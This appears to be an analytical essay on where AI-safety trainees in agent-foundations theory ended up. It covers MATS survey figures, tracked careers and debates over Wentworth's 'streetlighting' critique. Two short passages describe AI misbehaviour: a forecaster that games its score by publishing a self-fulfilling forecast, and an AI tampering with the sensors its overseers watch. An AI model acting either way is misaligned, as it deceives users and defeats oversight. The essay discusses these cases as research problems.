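Independent research can also be precarious, since it usually depends on grants. One respondent, who had been applying for AI safety jobs for years, had tried short-term grants and found them too stressful. Since MATS, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer.

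Most respondents (68%) had published alignment research during or since the program. MATS reports that 78% thought their publication would "possibly" or "probably" not have happened without the program, but the combined figure doesn't show how many chose the weaker answer, "possibly". About a quarter said MATS had made their work appear sooner, and 8% said it had made the work much better.

A common worry about programs like this is that their trainees will help build more powerful AI. MATS first reported that 7% of respondents were doing so, then corrected this to 1.4%, or one person, because the first figure included late answers and people from later programs. By September 2024, three alumni of the first four programs had reported doing such work. MATS quotes their job descriptions in another copy of the report. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training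 a language model, and one of them combined it with alignment. The third worked on safety-related startups at an incubator.

### What the surveys miss about theorists

MATS did not report outcomes for theory trainees separately, and a separate figure would have been unreliable because the group was so small. If theorists made up 13% of respondents, the agency track's share of trainees in winter 2024-25, there were only about nine of them. If five of those nine were still doing theory, for example, the true rate among similar trainees could easily be anywhere from about a quarter to more than four fifths.

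A few of the anonymous answers clearly come from people interested in agent foundations. One respondent was doing "prosaic agent foundations" on MIRI's Agent Foundations team. MIRI parted with that team at the end of June 2024, so the job no longer existed when MATS published its results in September. Another respondent had left agency theory in their daily work but hadn't given up on it. They were trying to break neural networks into parts, and expected that understanding the parts would allow interpretability to start properly, then agent foundations, and finally alignment.

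A third respondent was staying in graduate school to apply game theory and decision theory to AI safety. A fourth, apparently working at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), said that without MATS they would have learned more programming first and probably done some agent foundations later. For this person, the program mainly affected the timing of their work on agent foundations.

MATS says on its 2026 home page that it has trained over 527 people and that 80% of its alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security. It gave about the same percentage in an earlier notice, when the total was 446. In an announcement for summer 2026, MATS specified that the 80% refers to alumni who finished before 2025, and added that 10% of this group had co-founded an active AI safety startup.

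In 2024 MATS told a commenter that it was looking up where each alumnus worked, since this was usually public. If the 80% figure comes from that search, it is better evidence than the survey because it doesn't depend on who chose to reply. Either way, the figure doesn't show how many alumni kept working on theory, because it counts an agency theorist who moves to testing language models as a success.

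MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. An unsigned analysis, *C8 — Where do MATS alumni go?*, breaks down 106 of them by the last round each person attended, in groups of 4 to 20. Its figures for employers are hard to believe. Combining the groups, about 95% of people were at an AI safety organization and 81% were at a company building the most advanced AI, so at least three quarters would have to be in both categories. A few people on companies' safety teams might reasonably count twice, but hardly that many. The written summary gives a lower range for safety organizations, from 50% to over 80%.

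The summary also states that alumni named new skills less often than connections or a stronger résumé as the way MATS had helped them, but the table just above it shows 32 mentions of skills, 30 of a stronger résumé and 24 of connections.

The publication figures are more plausible. About 64% of the 106 respondents reported publishing something since MATS, close to the 68% in the first survey. Only a third of the most recent group had done so, presumably because they had just finished. But the breakdown by group starts with summer 2023 and leaves out 17 respondents, who probably came mostly from the 2021 and 2022 rounds, which included many of the trainees most relevant here.

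### Following nineteen people

The alternative is to follow individuals. The table covers 19 people from Wentworth's 2022 stream, Soares's team at MIRI, Refine, and AI Safety Camp's projects on modularity, soft optimization and agent structure. A person counts as traced if something is known about their work in 2024 or later, other than reports on what they did in the program.

| Latest known work | Number | People |
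| --- | --- | --- |
| Agency theory | 3 | Alex Altair, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Johannes Mayer |
| Other technical safety work | 3 | Lucius Bushnaq, Benjamin Kolb, Thomas Kwa |
| Policy or forecasting | 2 | Peter Barnett, Thomas Larsen |
| Field-building | 1 | Linda Linsefors |
| Left AI safety | 0 | |
| Not traced | 10 | Garrett Baker, Paul Bricman, Chin Ze Shen, Chu, Stephen Fowler, Jeremy Gillen, Vivek Hebbar, JamesH, Tamsin Leake, James Lucassen |

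Three of the nine people traced were still in agency theory. The other ten were not traced, so the share among all 19 could be anywhere from 16% to 68%. The untraced people have not necessarily left the field. Gillen, for example, published a long report with Barnett in January 2024, but it grew out of their time with Soares and so doesn't show what Gillen did next.

The zero for people who left is particularly weak evidence, because people who stay in AI safety are easier to trace, through staff pages, forum posts and projects, than people who go back to ordinary software work. The same bias affects who is on the list, because most of the names from Wentworth's stream come from posts. Seven of the 19 people listed were in that stream or very probably were, though about 15 people took part in one of its exercises. Four of the five participants in Gillen's soft optimization team are also missing,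 as are the other members of the modularity and agent structure teams. Including all of them would probably lower the share known to be doing theory.

Not everyone had planned to become a theorist. Each of Wentworth's three-person teams had only one theorist, so perhaps a third of his trainees had theory as their main job. In *MATS Models*, Wentworth calls theory skills the hardest to recognize, especially because theorists often explain themselves badly. A résumé with plenty of machine-learning experience was usually enough to identify an experimentalist. Employers presumably also find theorists harder to recognize.

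Crediting a career to one program is also hard, because at least seven of the 19 spent time in two or more of MATS, MIRI, the camp and Refine. Refine may have helped Linsefors, for example, but it didn't turn her into a field-builder, since she was running AI Safety Camp both before and after it.

### From Wentworth to Washington

Larsen's route is the best documented. By MATS's account, he spent summer 2022 with Wentworth and the following winter with Soares, and wrote a detailed overview of approaches to AI safety during that time. He continued the work at MIRI, then left to found the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for AI safety. By 2026 he was a researcher at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop, and helped the Long-Term Future Fund decide on grants.

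Larsen says that without MATS he would have been studying infra-Bayesianism alone because he liked mathematics, with no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered. He estimates that he learned about alignment more than three times as fast with MATS. He can only guess how fast he would have learned otherwise, and MATS published the estimate on a page meant to attract applicants. But he also describes specific changes. He came to see the alignment problem in more depth and could concentrate on what confused him most. This was a real benefit to him, even though he didn't become an agency theorist.

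Barnett also ended up near policy, but without such an obvious change of employer. In 2025 Barnett helped announce MIRI's fellowship in technical governance, which covers questions such as how countries could check that others are keeping an agreement about AI. MIRI had meanwhile turned from theory to policy and public communication, so a trainee who had come for its theory could end up in a different field while staying close to the organization.

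Kwa moved toward experiments. According to METR's *Thomas Kwa*, he did interpretability research through MATS after his time at MIRI, then joined the technical staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. This fits his view that research on neural networks might need more data before it needs better concepts. He entered MATS, a program for newcomers, after a year with one of the field's most senior theorists. One might expect the opposite order, which Larsen and Lucassen followed when they went from MATS to MIRI.

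Bushnaq brought his ideas about modularity to Apollo Research, where he was working on interpretability in 2024. He has said that no other program he knew of could have replaced AI Safety Camp in getting him into the field. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive and a MATS trainee in winter 2022-23, says on MATS's home page that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Six people from the camp, including two co-founders, were working at Apollo in 2024. Both men can be right, but adding up the programs' lists of successes would count some achievements twice.

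Kolb kept working on soft optimization but switched from making arguments to running experiments. The 2025 team's tests of quantilizers were another part-time camp project, so they don't necessarily mean that Kolb has made a career of this research.

MATS also publicizes the case of Johannes Treutlein, who is not in the table because he spent summer 2022 with Evan Hubinger. His early work was theoretical and included a published paper on how to get honest answers from a forecaster whose forecasts affect what happens.

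Suppose an AI system publishes the probability *p* of a run on a bank, and a higher forecast frightens more customers, so that the true probability becomes 0.2 + 0.6*p*. The system's penalty is the square of its error, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. Under this penalty, a system normally does best by reporting the probability it believes.

- If the system forecasts 50%, the true probability is also 50%, so the forecast is accurate. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.5² + 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.25.
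- If it forecasts 100%, the true probability is only 80%. But the expected penalty is 0.8 × 0² + 0.2 × 1² = 0.20.

The only accurate forecast gets the worst score, because the system can score better by pushing customers toward a more predictable outcome. After MATS, Treutlein started a doctorate at a center for AI safety research at UC Berkeley. Since 2024 he has worked on alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, deliberately looking for ways that safety methods fail. A theorist's interest in bad incentives is useful in that job. MATS credits its program with the paper, but his doctorate also contributed to his later career.

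### Three projects in three weeks

A trainee's final project is not a reliable guide to their later career. In *How (not) to choose a research project*, Garrett, Chu and Johannes describe their first three weeks in Wentworth's stream. Wentworth had drawn the original teams from a hat. One of Garrett's first teammates was recovering from COVID and the other was too busy with problems in other projects to do any alignment research, so several trainees asked Wentworth to rearrange the teams, and he readily agreed.

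The new team's first project was to find a general method for finding the right mathematical definition of any intuitive concept. They planned to start with toy concepts such as roundness and work up to agency and optimization. Wentworth called the idea the best he had heard yet, but the team explains in a footnote that it was among the first he had looked at and that the others were even worse. After reading a book on probability by the physicist E. T. Jaynes and talking to another alignment researcher, the team decided the idea was silly.

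For their second project, they hoped to improve information theory with ideas from logical induction or infra-Bayesianism. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of how this would solve alignment, and they didn't have a good one.

Their third idea was an experiment comparing a language model's weights before and after reinforcement learning, which seems to make such models act more like agents. They could then restore small groups of weights to their old values and see how the behavior changed. A chess-playing model might choose different moves, or produce output that wasn't a move at all. A commenter doubted that this would work, because the training might also change the model's abilities and goals. The commenter added that researchers could barely measure how much one part of a network interacted with another, let alone tell which changes had to do with agency. The team replied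 that even rough observations could be informative.

Within a month, these trainees had gone from looking for definitions to planning experiments on language models. Garrett was almost certainly Garrett Baker, who posted on LessWrong that August about changing the important-looking parameters of a network. Johannes was very likely Johannes Mayer, who led an agent foundations project at AI Safety Camp in 2025. MATS lists that summer's other Johannes, Treutlein, with Hubinger. Mayer has written about coming close to burnout at times during a camp project, but mostly feeling happier than usual because it was finally possible to work as hard as Mayer wanted.

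MATS gives little attention to the agency theory work from that summer. Its *Summer 2022* features two studies of neural networks as examples of research. One found strange pieces of text that made a language model misbehave, and the other worked out how small networks learn a kind of algebra. The second has 144 citations. Few posts about the definition of agency will ever reach that number, since many academic citation counts don't include forums.

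### From trainee to teacher

Some theory trainees soon began teaching others. Hebbar published under the MATS heading on LessWrong in February and May 2022. By October, SERI was advertising him as a mentor for the winter round, alongside Soares and Wentworth. Gillen trained under Wentworth in summer 2022 and co-wrote a project proposal on LessWrong with Larsen and JamesH. The next year, Gillen was leading a team at AI Safety Camp.

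These quick promotions show how few experienced people were available. A mentor who was a beginner a few months earlier remembers what beginners find confusing, but has seen very few research ideas succeed or fail. In its 2024 survey, MATS found that the less valuable mentors generally had very little time for their trainees or less mentoring experience. Hebbar may well have been an exception, since he was an unusually strong newcomer whose work was already part of Wentworth's teaching by the end of 2022.

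Gietelink Oldenziel took longer to gain influence but probably has more of it than anyone else from Refine. After the program ended in 2022, Gietelink Oldenziel, one of its five participants, helped organize ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment. MATS then added five advisers for summer 2025, including Gietelink Oldenziel, who had a say in which researchers would mentor its trainees. That summer, 115 people applied to be mentors, up from 87 for the previous winter. The role bears on the concern that led Adam Shimi to create Refine, which was that established researchers shaped newcomers too much.

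Gietelink Oldenziel doesn't seem to have used this position to argue that only theory matters. When Wentworth praised ILIAD as a rare exception in a field where he thought most research was worthless, Gietelink Oldenziel appreciated the compliment but thought the dismissal was unfair and that some mainstream work on interpretability and supervising AI was valuable. That attitude is useful in an adviser, since MATS asks advisers to judge other people's research. The agency theory row in the table is less certain, because most of what he has visibly done since Refine is organizing and advising. Moving him to the field-building row would leave only two theorists.

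Gietelink Oldenziel also helped announce the agent foundations conference planned for Carnegie Mellon in March 2026. Another organizer, David Udell, was very probably a former trainee too. LessWrong lists five posts by Udell under the MATS heading from August 2022 to January 2023, most of them about shard theory. Udell has stayed interested in the theory of agents for about four years, even though there are few jobs in it.

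The strongest sign that theory trainees stayed and taught others comes from AI Safety Camp's 2025 edition. Johannes Mayer and Matthias Mayer, who had both probably been MATS trainees in 2022, led two of its three agent foundations projects. Matthias Mayer's post on the underlying structure of computational systems appears under the MATS heading from September 2022. The camp screens its leads only lightly, so leading a project is evidence that both had kept going and wanted to teach, but not that they had become senior researchers.

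Similarly, Gergely Szucs went from Kosoy's MATS stream to preparing lectures on her agenda. Very few people know infra-Bayesianism well enough to teach it, so a former trainee could save Kosoy a lot of time by teaching the early parts.

Other alumni built organizations in neighboring parts of theory. Jesse Hoogland joined Hubinger's stream in winter 2022-23 and became interested in how AI systems develop during training. He helped organize two conferences, one on using singular learning theory for alignment, and now runs Timaeus, a research organization in the same area. MATS would put this mathematical work in its Theory track, but it studies how networks learn rather than what agents are. An anonymous respondent to the 2024 survey, possibly Hoogland, reported organizing two conferences on singular learning theory and said the conferences would probably not have happened without MATS.

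The clearest example of a new fellowship in agent foundations is Altair's at Dovetail, which invited applications for 2026. Altair had practice directing newcomers from leading AI Safety Camp's agent structure team in 2024, but the camp had not trained him as a theorist. AIXI Labs also takes research fellows in agent foundations, and one of its founders, Cole Wyeth, learned the subject during a doctorate. MATS may produce more founders, because its home page now lists a separate track for people who want to start organizations or training programs. For now, someone who wants to learn agent foundations from a former trainee has only a handful of places to apply, and Dovetail's fellowship is about as short as the ten-week programs MATS used to run.

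## Do short programs push trainees away from the hardest theory?

John Wentworth thinks newcomers who try the hardest theory problems in a short program will usually end up doing something else. He argued this in *The Field of AI Alignment* in December 2024, after several attempts at training newcomers himself. By then, at least one of his former trainees, Thomas Larsen, had left theory for policy.

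Wentworth calls the problem streetlighting, after the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. A streetlighting researcher chooses a problem because it is tractable, not because solving it matters most. Wentworth believes most alignment researchers do this. In the post, he offers an explanation of how a field could get that way, but he doesn't try to prove his claim and refers doubters to his earlier writing.

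### Alice and Bob

Wentworth imagines two newcomers with computer science degrees from mid-tier universities. Both join MATS or AI Safety Camp, or get a short grant. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows when people can't check for themselves. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly realizes that she has no way to approach it, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate between AI systems. He gets some toy results and feels he is making progress, so he keeps going. Funders keep paying him because they can easily see that he has made progress on something but can hardly measure whether it helps humanity survive.

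This story could happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest. But one commenter objected to the example itself because no proof rules out either line of research, and thought people often give up on an approach at the first apparent obstacle. On that view, Alice may have left too early.

Some invented numbers show how strong the effect could be. Suppose 50 trainees work on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. In ten weeks, 10% of the first group and 70% of the second produce a visible result. Funders pay only those who do, and the survivors then face the same odds again:

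| | Hard problems | Easy problems | Share on hard problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After one round | 5 | 35 | 12.5% |
| After two rounds | 0.5 | 24.5 | 2% |

The result would be the same if all 100 people were equally talented. Wentworth acknowledges that it would also be the same if the easy problems were the right ones to work on. The model explains why a field might fill up with tractable work regardless of that work's value, so it can't be evidence that the work is worthless.

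It assumes that funders reward only visible results, and that people who miss out can't find money elsewhere. The first assumption is too harsh for MATS. In late 2025 Ryan Kidd of MATS said that 75% of all trainees in the latest program had received an extension. Suppose, in the invented example, that everyone with a visible result gets an extension and MATS picks the rest of the 75 at random from the other trainees. About 31 people on hard problems and 44 on easy ones would continue, so the share on hard problems would fall only from 50% to 42%.

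That is a much weaker filter, though extensions end too, and then people need a job or a grant. Funders of theory sometimes pay for unfinished work. AI Safety Camp's modularity team, for example, got a grant before it had proved anything. But a trainee can't count on that, and may choose a safer project long before any funder decides.

### The flinch

Wentworth doesn't think selection explains everything, because he sees individual newcomers drift toward easy problems too. His example is Carol, who is also interested in eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that a capable AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to watch it. Its overseers might never detect a failure, so they couldn't learn from it or train the system to avoid it. Carol wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors, but she sees nowhere to start and turns back to something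 easier within seconds.

Wentworth thinks Carol comes up with her reasons afterwards. She may say that the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, that an easier version is still useful progress, or that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. If someone talks her out of one reason, she will find another. But he thinks she usually doesn't reconsider the matter at all, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

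Each of those reasons could be correct, which is a weakness in this account. Mathematicians routinely solve an easier version of a problem first, and sometimes that leads them to the method for the full one. Someone who had thought hard about the choice would give Wentworth the same explanation as someone who had flinched, and he says in advance that he won't debate the explanations in the comments. Another commenter asked whether the flinch happens at all, since people in the field often win approval by pointing out a new difficulty. They do, but pointing out a difficulty is much less unpleasant than working on it for a year without results.

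Selection and flinching have different remedies. Longer funding would help Alice, who has no results yet, but it wouldn't do much for Carol, who would spend the extra time on the easier problem.

### A physics postdoc's tools

Wentworth's remedy is to recruit different people. He estimates that making any progress on the hardest problems takes roughly the skill and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc. He doesn't care about the degree itself, and has only an undergraduate one, but he thinks doctorates in almost any other technical field, including machine learning, don't provide comparable general skills. In his experience, physicists who understand the hard parts of alignment tend to see places to start immediately. He blames the shortage of such people on recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, which he says mostly attract ordinary science and engineering undergraduates.

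He had tried training people instead, and concluded that "there just isn't a substitute for years of technical study". This is more pessimistic than his 2022 estimate of about a year. But his courses offered a few weeks of exercises, so his experience is good evidence that a short course can't replace a technical background, and little evidence about what a full year could do.

Replying to a commenter, Wentworth said he had physics postdocs in mind mostly because they know so much applied mathematics. People usually start on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they already know and borrowing the tools that worked there. He thought self-study could in principle supply most of this knowledge, but that most people who try it fail because they lose motivation. So a newcomer without the background could still learn it, but would need several years and some way of staying motivated,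 and a ten-week program provides neither.

The commenter listed different requirements, the most important being a willingness to stay confused, as Darwin and Einstein did for years without publishable results on their main questions. Another participant was skeptical, having seen little promising output from people who aspire to work this way. A third pointed out that funders would struggle to decide whom to pay if good work can go years without visible results.

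Critics also said Wentworth had the facts about MATS wrong. In LessWrong's later review of posts from 2024, one reviewer gave the post −4 points and listed trainees' technical backgrounds among Wentworth's verifiable errors. MATS's figures partly support the reviewer. In summer 2023, when Wentworth was himself a mentor, 63% of trainees had a graduate degree or were studying for one. The following winter, 17% had a master's as their highest degree and another 10% had doctorates. MATS also said around 10% of its trainees in 2023 were postdocs, and it wanted more of them.

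Most of these people were not ordinary undergraduates, so Wentworth's claim about the entry route is probably wrong for MATS. He could still be right about the missing skill, because the figures don't show what anyone had studied, and few of them may have had the mathematics he was asking for.

#### A physicist asks what to do

One reader of the post was almost exactly the person Wentworth wanted to recruit. They were doing a doctorate in field theory, had taught themselves the background for several research projects, and were worried about AI. They had no alignment ideas of their own yet and would gladly have worked for someone with grand theoretical ambitions while learning. Their only lead was to apply to MATS, which sounded to them like "a great way to end up doing streetlight research".

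Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, disagreed with a suggestion that one useless MATS project would do a physicist little harm. He wrote that it would use up motivation and hope, and that the people around the physicist would press them toward tractable work during the program and afterwards. The physicist would soon be worrying about extensions, grant applications and which organization to join. Benson-Tilsen would rather give such a person $30,000 a year to think about alignment from scratch.

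In a reply, someone who was very probably Kidd defended good mentors and peers who look for flaws in one's ideas, but agreed that trainees shouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so early. The same person wished some trainees could explore for one or two years without a deadline every six months. The MATS Residency now offers up to two years, but a physicist with no alignment ideas yet would be unlikely to get in.

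The risk in Benson-Tilsen's plan is that people may not produce radically new agendas even when given the freedom to try. Refine's participants had similar freedom for three months, and none of them produced one. Nobody knows whether any of them would have done so with a year each.

### Suppose the tractable work is the right work

Kidd had answered a similar complaint a year before Wentworth's post. In summer 2023, about a third of MATS trainees' final projects tested AI systems or demonstrated dangerous behavior, and a fifth were on interpretability. A commenter worried that MATS was favoring projects with quick feedback and visible output over neglected ones, and guessed that those shares should be at most half as large.

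Kidd replied that MATS was then mainly a program for prosaic alignment, and intentionally so. Kidd thought projects that often "touch reality" were the best bet for preventing a catastrophe. MATS supported more speculative research, including agent foundations, chiefly for its "exploration value". Such work might lead to a new approach, and it would be useful if the main approach failed.

Kidd added that MATS's choice of mentors depended partly on what its funders wanted, and that MATS was looking for other funders so it could make more speculative bets. This resembles Wentworth's selection effect, but it acts on mentors before any trainee arrives. MATS had turned down only about two would-be mentors that summer, though, so the small amount of theory was mostly due to who had offered to teach.

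In the invented example, a trainee is seven times as likely to get a result on an easy problem, so a funder should prefer the hard problem only if one result there is worth more than seven easy ones. Kidd would presumably say that most hard theory results are worth less than that. Wentworth thinks most of the easy results contribute nothing toward aligning superintelligence, so they would not be worth funding at any success rate. The reviewer who gave his post −4 points wrote that much of what he calls streetlighting is correct prioritization by tractability. Counting where trainees end up could not settle this disagreement, because it is about what the results are worth.

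Leo Gao, an AI researcher, agreed that most prosaic work is streetlighting but didn't think the field was going wrong, because most work in any field is poor and a few people do good work anyway. Gao compared alignment to the study of language, where skeptics had long insisted that neural networks were only learning surface patterns. Wentworth answered that he could tolerate a lot of bad work, but that in alignment the bad work was also the work that spread. Gao replied that this had been true of AI itself. Many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's early language model, and hardly anyone noticed the paper showing how predictably such models improve with size.

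By the end of the exchange, Wentworth had conceded that interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if there were about ten times as much time as the world seemed to have. He didn't count interpretability as prosaic alignment, because he thought its culture was different. But it is one of the biggest subjects at MATS and attracts a lot of people who might otherwise do theory. If it could work given enough time, some trainees who leave agent foundations for it are moving to another serious attempt on the same problems, and the disagreement is partly about how quickly interpretability can succeed.

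Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel thought Wentworth's dismissal of mainstream research was unfair, would antagonize people and would make it harder to win support for agent foundations. He argued that theory might come too late or fail altogether while prosaic ideas succeed, and that if theory does succeed, it will have to connect with "pretty mundane, prosaic things". He passed on a comment from another researcher, Adam Shai, who thought people who reject the mainstream approach should show that theirs works better. Shai wrote that turning an idea into an experiment or a model is partly a way to persuade others, but also one of the main ways researchers can find out that they are fooling themselves.

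Someone replying to Gietelink Oldenziel made a better case for theory than Wentworth's post does. They accepted that prosaic research is valuable, but pointed out that many more people already do it, so one more researcher will usually add less there than in theory. That could be true even if most existing prosaic work is excellent, so it gives MATS a reason to keep some places for theorists without believing that everyone else is working on the wrong problems.

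### What gets a trainee noticed

Oliver Habryka argued with Kidd in late 2025 about the people MATS now selects. Habryka worried that as a program becomes more prestigious, more people apply to advance their careers and learn to do well on whatever it measures. Kidd pointed out that MATS had become much harder to get into, that scores on a coding test had risen, and that mentors were rating trainees more highly. Habryka answered that one would expect the acceptance rate to fall if more people were trying to game the process. Habryka guessed that ratings had risen because MATS now had more mentors who mainly wanted machine-learning skill, and had become good at finding it.

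Kidd, who helps run MATS, said this was basically correct and considered it "a feature, not a bug". Kidd sorts researchers into types, including "Iterators", who push research forward through experiments, and "Connectors", who are stronger on new theoretical ideas. Habryka doubted that these types captured much that mattered. Kidd thought the share of strong Connectors at MATS had fallen, though their number had probably grown along with the program. Kidd attributed the fall to mentors and agendas shifting toward experiments, and thought it might reverse as AI takes over more of the Iterators' work.

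A MATS mentor in the same discussion, very probably Richard Ngo, found most of the projects at a recent poster session shallow. The mentor blamed incentives, arguing that even when mentors want trainees to think carefully, a project that outsiders can easily understand does more for a trainee's career. As an alternative, the mentor described a 2017 internship spent sitting and thinking about AI safety for three months. It produced a few blog posts and nothing very impressive to an employer, but it seemed to have encouraged deeper thinking later. For the latest group, the mentor had picked people who would be happy to spend the whole program that way.

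This experiment is easy to run and worth running, because it changes what a trainee feels obliged to produce without making the program longer. But it can't change what employers look for afterward, and it depends on finding such a mentor. One person with no doctorate or coding skills wrote that they had wanted a stream where they could think, write and be challenged until they had an idea worth pursuing, but that most mentors seemed to want help testing a specific hypothesis.

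### Other reasons to leave

If Wentworth's selection model is the main explanation, people should leave hard theory mostly when a grant ends or an application fails, and those with the most results to show should stay longest. If flinching is more important, they should change topics earlier, while they still have funding. If the main obstacle is missing technical knowledge, people with strong mathematics or physics should stay longer than others.

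The individual cases fit these predictions unevenly. Garrett, Chu and Johannes gave up two conceptual projects in their first three weeks with Wentworth, long before anyone decided about an extension. The timing fits a flinch, but they dropped the second project because they couldn't show how it would help, which is a sensible reason. Thomas Kwa cut back to part-time on Nate Soares's team because he lacked concrete problems, much as Alice gives up, and a loss of funding played no part.

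Gergely Szucs, who has a doctorate in mathematics, stayed with Vanessa Kosoy's difficult agenda, while Peter Barnett, who has a master's in physics, went into technical governance. Two cases are too few to show whether technical knowledge affects who stays with hard theory, and neither of them was a physics postdoc.

Trainees also move away from theory for reasons that have little to do with what they achieve. One is the shortage of jobs. Abram Demski had years of published results and still lost his job when MIRI gave up its theory team, which selection for visible output can't explain. Another is that, as Habryka pointed out to Kidd, the organizations with the most money want machine-learning researchers, and their jobs are among the best paid and most prestigious anywhere. A trainee who takes one may have found theory manageable but preferred the pay.

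Wentworth describes a version of this at AI companies. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build powerful AI and also needs a safety strategy. The executive consults two safety thinkers, one who believes alignment is incompatible with racing and one whose views might barely allow it, and adopts the second thinker's views. Researchers who join the company then work on problems that make sense under those views. If this happens often, it would pull people away from some kinds of theory even if they were easy.

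A trainee who shares Soares and Yudkowsky's doubt that theory can deliver in time can also rationally move to policy, even if the theory is going well. Kosoy wrote in a comment on Wentworth's post that when MIRI effectively admitted defeat, many people concluded that anything resembling agent foundations was doomed. She thinks this was a mistake, because MIRI had its own problems, including poor organization and too little attention to earlier research by others. She also thinks MIRI's extreme pessimism hurt motivation, because people who found it unbearable could simply decide to assume that MIRI was wrong.

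These explanations predict different departure dates. If MIRI's verdict or beliefs about timelines led people to leave, departures should cluster after MIRI's announcements and major AI advances, and should include people with secure funding and good results. If selection was the cause, departures should follow individual funding decisions, whatever the year. Published career histories rarely give an exact date or a reason for leaving.

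MATS could test part of this with records it probably has. It could compare what theory trainees who narrowly won an extension were working on two years later with what those who narrowly missed one were working on. If those who missed out left theory much more often, money was an important cause. If both groups left at the same rate, the better explanations would be jobs, changed beliefs or the difficulty of the problems. Few theory trainees in any one round can have been borderline cases, so MATS would have to combine many rounds to learn much.
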